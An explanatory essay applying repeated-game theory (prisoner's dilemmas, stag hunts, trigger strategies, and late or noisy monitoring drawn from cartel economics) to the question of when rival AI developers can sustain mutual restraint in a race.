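# Mutual restraint in repeated races when rivals see each other's moves late or unclearly

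## The game that rivals in a race play

Two AI developers each have a new model nearly ready. Each must decide whether to release it at once or hold it back while safety work catches up, and neither will learn what the other chose until later. Each would rather they both wait than both rush, but each would gain by rushing while the other waits. They face the same choice again a few months later with their next models.

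Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with such situations since about 1950. The central question is when rivals will hold back together if they do not trust each other and nobody can force them to. The answer depends largely on how much each can see of the other's moves, and how soon. A rival shows restraint by keeping development or release to the agreed or expected pace, and races by going as fast as possible. A deviation is racing while the other rival still shows restraint.

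The idea that enemies might share an interest in restraint owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, is a special case that hardly arises outside a war of extermination. In nearly every other conflict, both sides would like to avoid some outcomes. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) added that this common interest does not depend on trust or good faith. His example was the pause in nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union were then keeping without a signed agreement or any right of inspection. He thought the pause held partly because each side would probably resume testing if the other did.

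### A single period

Suppose the developers choose only once. The payoffs below go to the developer whose choice is on the left. The numbers are invented, and the letters are the standard labels for temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker (S).

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Race** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by showing restraint. So each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. Taking turns at racing would give each developer an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint.

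Any game with payoffs ordered T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues sometimes cooperated, although in equilibrium they would have defected every time.

### When the game repeats

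Repetition matters because a player can make its next move depend on what its rival did before. How much it matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each period it has to wait. Ordinary impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the race will end before the next period comes. A developer that values next period's profit at 95% of today's, and sees a 20% chance that the race will be over by then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. (Models in continuous time use a discount rate, r, instead. Over a period of length Δ, δ equals e^(−rΔ).)

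Now let both developers follow a trigger strategy: show restraint until the other deviates, then race for ever. Each sees the other's move at the end of every period. A developer that keeps to restraint earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A developer that deviates earns 5 once, and then 1 in every later period:

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In letters, the condition is

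δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat behind it is believable, because once the rival has started to race for good, racing is the best reply.

With these payoffs, the 0.5 threshold is easy to meet. A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.95 over six months. Its δ would fall below 0.5 only if the race had nearly an even chance of ending in each half-year. So when restraint fails between patient rivals, the cause is probably something this calculation leaves out, such as late or unclear news.

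Temporary punishment can sustain restraint. If the developers race for three periods after a deviation and then return to restraint, δ must be at least about 0.54. With two periods, it must be at least about 0.62. One period is not enough for any δ below 1, because the deviator gains 2 today and loses only 2 tomorrow.

Racing for ever remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, holds that patient enough players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on it. The theory therefore shows that restraint is possible but does not predict it. Players may also disagree about which outcome to sustain. The LessWrong essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that two players whose trigger strategies make incompatible demands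 can end up punishing each other for ever.

The other caution is that restraint fails if both players know which period is the last. Both race in that period because no future remains to protect. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### Late news and unclear news

The condition above assumes that rivals learn of each other's moves promptly and correctly. News can also be late or wrong, and these two failures have different effects. For example, two households that share a well might agree to save water in a drought.

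- **Lag.** The households compare exact meter readings, but only once every three months. A cheat is certain to come to light, after up to three months of extra water.
- **Noise.** They have no meters and judge by the level of the well, which also drops in hot weather. A low level may mean cheating or only heat.
- **Public monitoring.** Both look at the same gauge in the same well, and each knows that the other has seen the same number. They can agree on when to start punishing and when to stop.
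- **Private monitoring.** Each judges by the water pressure at its own tap. One may notice a drop that the other does not, and neither knows what the other noticed. If one starts to punish, the other may take it for an unprovoked deviation.

A lag lets a deviator collect 5 instead of 3 for longer. Noise will also sometimes lead rivals to punish each other even though both have kept to the agreement.

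### How a race departs from the textbook

In the textbook game every period starts afresh, but in a race capability accumulates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's capability is the sum of its past development speeds, and its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm that deviates for a while gets ahead and stays ahead even if the rival starts racing in reply, so punishment deters less. Suppose, in the example, that the lead lets a deviator earn 2 a period instead of 1 for as long as both race. The required δ rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the deviator instead earns 3, no degree of patience can sustain restraint.

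Being ahead or behind may also change how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

The stakes also change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the same step forward can be harmless early in the race and dangerous later. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), finds that while risk is low compared with the profit from scaling up, a firm prefers to keep going whatever its rival does. Once risk is high, it prefers to stop if, and only if, the rival stops too, so the game can change during a race.

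A race can also end, and its ending may depend on how the players behave. δ can account for a fixed chance of ending, but not for a disaster that racing makes more likely, or for a victory. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that invest each round until one of them ends the game by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, a trigger strategy can hold the countries to the slower pace, provided that mutual restraint is better for them in the meantime than mutual racing. If AGI is close, few rounds remain in which the winner could be punished for racing, so the threat of punishment deters much less.

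### Stag hunts and deadlocks

Some races are stag hunts or deadlocks rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In a stag hunt, the best reply to restraint is restraint. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. In a deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
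|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | race | race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | show restraint | race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | race | race |

Information about a rival's moves affects restraint differently in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing the rival's present move doesn't help, because racing is the best reply whether the rival races or shows restraint. Information supports restraint only by making later punishment possible, so the players must expect to play again. In a stag hunt, assurance that the rival will show restraint can be enough even if the game is played once. With the numbers in the table, a developer should show restraint if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. In a deadlock, information about the rival's conduct won't produce restraint, since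 neither player wants it. Only information about the payoffs could matter, such as evidence that the technology is more dangerous than the players had thought.

The first two games are less distinct than they appear in the table. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like a stag hunt's. This happens in the example if δ is 0.75 and each developer chooses, once and for all, between the trigger strategy and racing forever. Two trigger players average 3 each per period, and two permanent racers average 1 each. When a permanent racer meets a trigger player, the racer averages 2 and the trigger player 0.75. These payoffs have the same order as a stag hunt's, but that order depends on the trigger player seeing the deviation and having time to respond.

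### Which game AI developers are in

The common view is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or something equally hopeless. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes two statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control deal near superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be very unstable because the reward for breaking out of it is so large. Hunter Ash stressed in 2026 that a country cannot retaliate after losing the AI race, whereas it could with nuclear weapons.

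Opponents reply that this view leaves out the danger to the winner. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the race's own assumption undermines it, because a system strong enough to overpower every military would also be the most dangerous to lose control of. If states see this, each prefers restraint so long as the other shows it, which makes the race a stag hunt (the paper calls it a trust dilemma). Their own example shows that this restraint is fragile, since a country still builds superintelligence when it sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if the country holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

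In formal models, which game the rivals play depends on the size of the gains and risks. Abraham and colleagues calculate the gain from sprinting as the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If that gain exceeds the shared harm from hasty development, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The LessWrong essay compares the value of winning, W, with the size of the loss, D, if control fails and everyone is ruined. It counts a world in which nobody builds as zero. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint once the chance of ruin exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if they are equal. The essay also finds a deadlock when the danger is very low and losing does less harm than winning does good.

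The essay is right that the harm of losing to a rival does not move this threshold, but that harm does affect how sure each side must be of the other's restraint. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and the harm of losing is 1. At an 11% chance of ruin, the race is already a stag hunt, but restraint is the better choice only for a player who is about 90% sure that its rival will show it too. At a 20% chance of ruin, the player needs to be only 44% sure, or 62% if losing is three times as bad. Just past the threshold, restraint is therefore nearly as hard to achieve in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, and Ash's worry applies again because each side needs very good information about the other.

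*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states, one of them ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the states think a loss of control would be and how wide the gap between them is. Both may pause, both may race, each may pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

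Nobody has measured the quantities that would settle whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and in any case the players act on what they believe those quantities to be. Heads of leading AI companies have said that they would slow down if everyone else did. A player in a stag hunt would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might well say it too. For most purposes the distinction matters less than the dispute suggests, because restraint in either game requires some way of knowing what the rival is doing. It matters most near the end of a race, when no later period remains for punishment and restraint is possible only in a stag hunt.

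### What kinds of evidence there are

Proofs show what follows from assumptions about payoffs and information, but not whether those assumptions hold. Models with estimated numbers suggest how large an effect might be, though many of the estimates are guesses. Laboratory experiments can show whether people or language models behave as the theory predicts, usually for small stakes and over a few minutes. Cartels and arms agreements involve real stakes and secrecy, but there is little record of undetected cheating. The conduct of AI developers up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period and comes largely from the developers' own accounts.

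## When rivals' moves are seen late

Suppose two developers see each other's moves exactly, but late. Each learns of the other's move L periods later than in the textbook game, where it learns at the end of the same period. A developer that deviates gets 5 for L + 1 periods before the rival responds, and 1 in every later period. It has no reason to return to restraint before the rival responds, because the rival will punish the first period of racing anyway.

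As an average per period, with later periods counting for less, the deviator earns 5 − 4δ^(L+1). A developer that keeps to restraint earns 3. Restraint therefore holds if δ^(L+1) is at least 0.5, or in letters if

δ^(L+1) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Extra periods before the news (L) | Periods of unanswered racing | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.84 |
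| 11 | 12 | 0.94 |

If each period is a month and developers see their rivals' moves after a lag of 11 extra months, mutual restraint can last only if the chance that the race will end is at most about 6% each month. That limit is lower if the developers also discount future profits.

A temporary punishment must last longer than the lag. A deviator that races unanswered for 12 months gains 2 a month, then loses 2 a month while both race. To deter this, the punishment must last at least 13 months, even if developers are very patient.

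### How long the lag can be

In continuous time, with L as the whole delay before the rival can reply, the condition becomes

L ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/r.

With the example payoffs, the longest tolerable lag is 0.69/r. Firms that discount at 10% a year and expect the race to go on indefinitely could tolerate a lag of almost seven years, so late news is a minor problem for rivals with a long future.

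The lag becomes a serious problem when the race may soon be over, which makes r high. At r = 0.5 a year, restraint holds with a lag of up to about 17 months, but at r = 2 the limit is only about 4 months. If r consists entirely of the chance that the race will end, the race has on average two years left at the lower rate and six months at the higher one. In that case, with these payoffs, restraint holds if the race is at least 50% likely to be still going when the news arrives.

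So restraint can collapse even if monitoring gets no worse. Inspections that uncover racing after six months are fast enough to sustain restraint at r = 0.5. If a breakthrough convinces both developers that the race will probably end within months, r rises to 2 and the same inspections are too slow.

These limits are too high for a race in which capability accumulates. If a deviator's lead again lets it earn 2 a period instead of 1 once both are racing, the longest lag at which restraint holds falls from 17 months to about 10 at r = 0.5, and from 4 months to less than 2.5 at r = 2. A longer lag would presumably also give the deviator a bigger lead, which would lower the limit further.

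At r = 2, the developers cannot sustain restraint just by making decisions more often if news still takes six months to arrive. Without a lag this would work, because δ is closer to 1 over a shorter period. It is 0.37 for periods of six months and 0.85 for periods of one month. With a six-month lag, shorter periods only mean that more of them pass before the rival replies. If decisions are monthly, a deviator races for seven months and δ^(L+1) is 0.31. With weekly decisions it is 0.35, and even with continuous decisions it is only 0.37, well short of the 0.5 that restraint needs.

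### News at a random time

Leaks and resignations do not keep to a timetable. Suppose instead that news of a deviation arrives at a constant rate ω, so that the mean lag is 1/ω. While it races unnoticed, a deviator gains T − R per unit of time. When the news arrives, it loses the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing for good, and that loss is worth (R − P)/r. Racing does not pay if the expected loss, ω(R − P)/r, is at least as large as the gain. The news rate must therefore satisfy

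ω ≥ r(T − R)/(R − P).

With the example payoffs, this condition becomes ω ≥ r. The mean lag can be as long as 1/r, compared with 0.69/r for a fixed lag.

| Discount rate r (per year) | Longest fixed lag | Longest mean lag if news is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 months | 120 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months |

News with an unpredictable delay is better than news with a fixed delay of the same average length. Suppose a race lasts a year on average and may end at any moment. If the news always takes exactly a year, it arrives before the race ends only 37% of the time, because most such races are over sooner. If the news also takes a year on average but may arrive at any moment, it arrives before the race ends half the time. The early reports help more than the late ones hurt, because a report that takes three years instead of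 two hardly matters when the race has probably ended by then.

The advantage depends on rivals eventually learning of a deviation. If a deviation has a 20% chance of never being discovered and is otherwise discovered after a fixed lag, the longest lag that can sustain restraint at r = 0.5 falls from 17 months to 11. If the chance that it is never discovered is above 50%, no lag is short enough to sustain restraint.

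### Secret price cuts

Economists first studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but can each gain by secretly undercutting the others. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treated policing these agreements as an information problem. Once the other members detect a price cut, they will match it, so a cut is profitable only while it stays secret.

Stigler also showed why some secret discounts are soon discovered. If each customer who gets a discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, a discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being revealed, and one to 1,000 customers is almost certain to be. A cartel member will therefore cut prices for a few large buyers rather than many small ones. Often no customer reveals the discount, and the other members have to infer it from the customers they lose. A few losses may be chance, but the same losses round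 after round probably aren't. The lag is then the time needed to gather enough evidence, and Stigler thought that repeated rounds would help little unless buyers bought often.

Orr and MacAvoy formally modeled the lag in 1965. According to a summary in the blog post *Cartels Are Sometimes Able to Continue Working in the Long Run* (2022), a price cutter in the model earns more until rivals learn of the cut and less once they match it. The cheater can calculate the most profitable cut, and cheating is more profitable than loyalty if the lag is long enough. This is the same comparison as in the formulas above, except that the cheater chooses the size of the deviation.

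Both approaches leave out what happens after the first discovery. Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, pointed out that a second round of cheating is less attractive because rivals are by then watching for it and will match a cut sooner. On several occasions, cartels seem to have matched a cheater's price for a while and then returned to the high price together. Ulen also noted that a cheater needs spare capacity to serve its extra customers. A railroad that buys or rents more wagons will probably alert its rivals before it has carried any extra freight. The lag therefore depends partly on how closely rivals watch for cheating and how visible the preparations are.

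### Waiting until the news is in

With random lags, a player that has heard nothing does not know whether the others have. One player might begin to punish while another still knows of no deviation. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that patient players can avoid this problem by waiting before they respond.

The simplest case is one where the lag has an upper limit. Suppose that the developers decide monthly and that news of each move arrives at most three months late. They divide the calendar into four threads. January, May and September belong to one thread, February, June and October to the next, and so on. In May each developer considers only what happened in January and earlier months in the same thread, and ignores any news about February or March. Everyone has the January news by then, so each thread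 is an ordinary repeated game without a lag, except that four months pass between turns, which makes the discount factor δ⁴. With the example payoffs, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84, as in the table for fixed lags. The same method works for other games and for noisy signals, as long as sufficiently patient players could sustain the outcome without a lag.

If lags have no upper limit, some news will arrive too late for the thread's next turn, however far apart the turns are. Fudenberg and colleagues have two models for this case.

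The first case has two players. Each player's signal of the other's move is almost always correct, but it arrives at a random time and occasionally never arrives. The players use so many threads that a signal seldom arrives too late for the thread's next turn, and they treat any that does as if it had never arrived. A late signal could still cause problems by changing what a player believes about the other's plans. To prevent this, the strategies divide each thread into blocks of several turns, an idea from earlier work by Hörner and Olszewski. Rewards and penalties carry over between blocks so that, at the start of each block, a player's best reply is the same whatever the other has seen, and signals from earlier blocks no longer matter. If errors and lost signals are rare enough, the folk theorem still holds. Fudenberg and colleagues did not know whether this is also true for three or more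 players.

The second model allows any number of players and a noisier signal. All of them eventually get the same signal about a given period, but at different times, and they can send each other messages that arrive at once. They proceed as follows:

1. They divide the periods into threads, as before.
2. Just before a thread's next turn, each player reports the signal from its last turn, or reports that it has seen nothing yet.
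3. If all the signals that they report agree, they act on that signal as if everyone had seen it.
4. If two reports conflict, or if nobody has seen anything, they play the one-period equilibrium (racing, in a prisoner's dilemma) in that thread for ever.

Players report honestly because a false report would probably contradict another player's and trigger the permanent punishment. The same risk deters a player that has seen no signal from inventing one, as long as at least one other player has probably seen the real signal. The proof therefore requires lags that rarely leave all players uninformed at once.

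Very patient players can lose most of the value of cooperation if permanent punishment can start by accident. Suppose there is a 1% chance each turn that nobody has seen the signal, which triggers the punishment. If the discount factor between turns is 0.9, the players keep about 92% of what cooperation would otherwise be worth to them. At 0.999 they keep only about 9%, because they care a great deal about a distant future in which the accident has almost certainly happened. Using more threads solves this by spacing out each thread's turns. With about 105 threads, a discount factor of 0.999 per period becomes 0.9 between the turns of a thread.

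In both models, each signal comes with the date of the move it describes. In one of the paper's examples, two friends exchange gifts by mail, and the postmark gives the date. But a developer that discovers a rival's secret model may not learn when the rival trained it, and so may not know whether that was before or after an agreement.

### When one side sees sooner than the other

Rivals may also differ in how quickly they can see each other's moves. With two players, each one's incentive to hold back depends on how soon the other sees its moves. If an open developer's moves become visible after one extra month and a secretive developer's after 11, the open developer needs a monthly δ of only 0.71 to hold back, while the secretive one needs 0.94. Mutual restraint fails if the secretive developer's δ is below that level, however well it can see the open developer's moves.

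When there are more than two players, one player who sees a defection quickly can partly offset another's delay. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 if all cooperate, 1 if all defect and 4 from defecting alone. If everyone sees every move immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's moves one period late, and all other moves are still seen immediately, the threshold for those two rises only to 0.414. This is because the third player punishes a defection immediately, cutting the defector's payoff from 4 to 2 in the next period. If both other players saw the defection one period late, the threshold would be about 0.58. As long as at least one player sees each defection immediately, the threshold in this game never exceeds 0.5,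 however late the slowest observer is.

Kinateder also proved a general folk theorem for fixed but unequal delays. In other games, punishment may hurt the players who carry it out, so they wait out the longest delay, until everyone has learned of the deviation, and then begin together.

### Late news that is also noisy

With clear signals, a longer lag weakens the threat of punishment and a random lag is better than a fixed one with the same mean. Both conclusions can reverse when the signals are noisy. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, studied a firm that sells to one customer after another. High effort earns it 1 per period if customers buy, and low effort adds an extra gain, G. The product turns out bad with probability p after high effort and with a larger probability, q, after low effort. Everyone learns the quality of each product, but only after a random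 lag. The most that a patient firm can earn in equilibrium is

1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1),

where E is the expected wait, in discounted periods, before the first report on any product arrives. Suppose that G is 0.5, p is 10% and q is 30%. Without a lag, noise costs the firm 0.25 out of a possible 1. For a very patient firm, a fixed lag of one period halves this cost to about 0.125.

The loss arises because customers must sometimes punish a firm that has worked hard, or their threat would be empty. A lag lets several reports accumulate, so customers can punish only after an unbroken run of bad ones, which a hard-working firm seldom gets. Holding reports back on purpose can have a similar effect. Random lags reduce this benefit because the first report tends to come early. If each report is equally likely to take no extra time or two extra periods, the mean lag is still one period, but the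 loss rises to about 0.14. Only the firm has future payoffs at stake in this model, so the result does not carry over directly to two developers who can both deviate.

### Impatient rivals

Folk theorems seldom specify how patient the players must be. Kinateder showed that delay can reduce what players can sustain over a range of discount factors δ below 1, but worked out how high δ must be only for the prisoner's dilemma. Obara and Bhaskar give an exact formula for the best payoff, but it applies only when δ is above some unspecified level.

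Impatience is normal in a race that may end soon, and making decisions more often does not remove it. Fudenberg and colleagues hold the lag at a given number of periods as the discount factor δ approaches 1. But if the lag is six months, shortening the periods moves δ toward 1 and increases the number of periods in the lag just as fast. They expected their results to hold if long lags became somewhat more likely as patience grew, but did not know how quickly that likelihood could rise before the results failed.

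When signals are clear and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the formulas for fixed and random lags already determine whether any strategy can sustain full restraint. Permanent racing is the harshest punishment one developer can impose on another, so if it cannot deter a deviation, no other strategy can. Impatient rivals may still keep a milder agreement. Stigler observed that a cartel with slow and incomplete detection must set its price only a little above the competitive level, to keep the temptation to cheat small. Suppose a partial slowdown gives each developer 2 instead of the 3 from full restraint, and breaking it gives 2.5 instead of 5. At r = 2, this agreement can survive a fixed lag of up to about six and a half months, compared with about four for full restraint.

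## When both sides see the same unclear signal

A developer that gets late but exact news can punish only real deviations, but one that gets noisy news may also punish a rival that showed restraint. Suppose two developers choose their pace each month without seeing each other's choices. At the end of the month, an outside observer sends both the same report, either good or bad, an arrangement called public monitoring. The report is bad with probability p if both showed restraint, and with a higher probability, q, if one of them raced. In the main example below, p is 10% and q is 50%.

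### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this situation for cartels. Each firm chooses its output in secret, but all of them see the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has produced too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price, and each keeps to its share of the monopoly output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they start a price war, in which they all return to competitive output for a fixed time before resuming the agreement. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the immediate gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

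In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that cheating would be unprofitable for the others, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand was the cause. They still start the price war, because each firm would overproduce if it expected a low price to go unpunished.

In Green and Porter's illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year, which is close to what Porter estimated for American railroads in the 1880s. In the model, these price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as evidence that a cartel was breaking down. Similarly, a period of racing between two AI developers would not prove that either had broken an agreement.

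The theory assumes a stable industry in which firms cannot single out one member for punishment. A race in which capability accumulates is not stable in this sense, so the numbers below probably overstate how well restraint would hold.

### What false alarms cost

In the example, a developer that races gains T − R = 2 this month and raises the chance of a bad report by q − p = 0.4. To deter it, a bad report must cost it at least 2/0.4 = 5 in future payoffs. But 10% of reports are bad even when both developers show restraint, so the threat costs each of them 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 a month. The best average payoff they can get from restraint, if they are always punished together, is therefore 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. In letters, it is

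R − p(T − R)/(q − p).

Very patient developers can impose this penalty by racing for four months after each bad report. Restraint then lasts ten months on average between punishments, and the average payoff is (10 × 3 + 4 × 1)/14, or about 2.43. Three months would be too short to deter a deviation. A lottery that sometimes shortens the punishment from four months to three raises the average payoff to 2.5.

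Less patient developers need a longer punishment. The harshest one is permanent racing, under which each developer loses δ(2.5 − 1)/(1 − δ). That loss reaches 5 only if δ is at least about 0.77.

| Chance of a bad report under restraint (p) | Chance after a deviation (q) | Best payoff | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.78 | 0.71 |
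| 10% | 50% | 2.50 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.00 | none |

In the last row, restraint is worth no more than permanent racing.

More patience does not remove this loss, although it does overcome a lag. At a δ of 0.9, the developers can use a lottery to choose about 37% of bad reports and respond to those with permanent racing. Restraint then lasts 27 months on average. At a δ of 0.99, they need to respond this way to only 3.4% of bad reports, and restraint lasts about 25 years. The payoff is 2.5 in both cases, because the more patient developers care correspondingly more about a collapse 25 years away.

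False alarms and missed deviations therefore do different kinds of damage. If the observer misses half of all deviations but never raises a false alarm, the developers keep the full payoff of 3 and need only a little more patience. If there are false alarms, the loss can also be written as (T − R)/(q/p − 1), so it depends on how many times more likely a bad report is after a deviation than after restraint. With the example payoffs, this ratio must be more than two for restraint to be worth anything.

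A milder agreement can still work when information is worse. For example, the partial slowdown gives each developer 2, or 2.5 for breaking it. If p is 25% and a breach raises the chance of a bad report to 50%, this agreement is worth 1.5, while full restraint is worth 1. A smaller breach is probably harder to detect, but the partial slowdown still beats racing as long as a breach raises the chance of a bad report above 37.5%.

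### Why only the best and worst futures matter

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for checking whether a subtler scheme, such as milder punishments for weaker evidence, could reduce the loss. However complicated the strategy, at any moment a player faces only a payoff today and a promised future payoff that depends on the next signal. The promise is credible if the future payoff is itself an equilibrium payoff.

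They call a set of payoffs self-generating if play today, together with promises taken from the same set, can deliver every payoff in it without tempting anyone to deviate. All the payoffs in such a set are equilibrium payoffs. In the main example with a δ of 0.77, the numbers 1 and 2.5 form such a set:

- Racing today, with a promise of 1 whatever the report, delivers 1.
- Restraint today, with a promise of 2.5 after a good report and 1 after a bad one, delivers 0.23 × 3 + 0.77 × (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1), or about 2.5. A developer that races instead also gets about 2.5, so it gains nothing.

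The best equilibria need only extreme promises about future play, which the paper calls the bang-bang property. When rivals are always punished together, each signal leads to either the best equilibrium or the worst. If the observer gave a score from 1 to 100 instead of just "good" or "bad", the developers would do better to punish the few most damning scores harshly than to punish many scores mildly.

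### Signals that show who deviated

Joint punishment is wasteful because both developers lose and nobody gains. Suppose instead that the observer reports on each developer separately, with the same error rates as before, and a developer that gets a bad report must pay the other 5. Racing gains a developer 2 but raises its expected payment by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it has no reason to race. If both show restraint, each pays and receives an average of 0.5 a month, so each keeps the full 3. If refusing to pay would end the agreement in permanent racing, a developer that owes 5 will pay as long as δ is at least about 0.71.

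Rivals who cannot pay each other can compensate each other through future play. After a bad report about one developer, that developer holds back for a while as the other goes ahead. The two then earn 5 between them instead of 6, so this works less well than money. But *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that patient players can make this loss as small as they like.

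Their proof uses the method of promises to achieve a payoff slightly below the maximum, drawing all promises from a small disc around that payoff. After each signal, the promised payoffs move slightly along the edge of the disc, so that one player gains roughly what the other loses. Because the edge curves, each step wastes an amount proportional to the square of its length. If 1 − δ becomes ten times smaller, the steps can be ten times shorter, and each wastes a hundredth as much. The number of steps that matter to the players grows only tenfold, so the total waste falls by a factor of ten.

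The theorem requires signals that help distinguish one player's deviations from another's. For any two players, no deviation by one may change the probability of each signal in exactly the same way as a deviation by the other. A single report that depends only on whether somebody raced does not meet this condition. Shifting payoff from the first developer to the second after a bad report would deter the first from racing but reward the second for racing.

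Cartels have used the same idea. In *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study firms that can see one another's sales but not prices. They show that in a class of such markets, joint punishment cannot sustain any collusion, but collusion becomes possible if firms that sell more than their quotas compensate the others.

Taking turns at racing can help even when both developers see the same single report. The developer whose turn it is to race is already going at full speed, so a bad report can shift future payoff toward it without tempting it to deviate. If bad reports are clearly more common when both race than when only one does, patient developers can average 2.5 each this way, even if p is 25%. But one developer would always be racing, so an agreement meant to slow the technology down would achieve much less.

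### Holding reports back

The observer can also reduce the loss by reporting less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is exact: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between moves, and a shorter lag before players get the accumulated information. With noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes can harm it if the players are patient.

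Suppose the observer releases reports in pairs, every two months, and the developers punish only if both reports in a pair are bad. This happens 1% of the time under restraint and 5% of the time if one developer races in one of the two months. Racing for a month therefore raises the chance of punishment by only four percentage points, so the punishment must lower a developer's payoff by 2/0.04 = 50, instead of 5, to offset the gain from racing. But under restraint, punishment follows only one pair in a hundred, so each developer's average loss is 0.5 every two months, or 0.25 a month. The average payoff rises from 2.5 to about 2.75. Racing in both months is not worthwhile either, because it gains 4 but raises the chance of punishment by 24 points, an expected loss of 12.

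Pairing the months helps because a single threat deters racing in both, so the developers bear the loss from it once instead of twice. The evidence of a single deviation is no stronger. Racing in one month makes a bad report for that month five times as likely, and it also makes two bad reports five times as likely.

| Reports released | Best payoff | Smallest monthly δ | Shortest average race |
|---|---|---|---|
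| Every month | 2.50 | 0.77 | 4 months |
| Every two months | 2.75 | 0.97 | 2.5 years |
| Every three months | 2.83 | 0.996 | 23 years |

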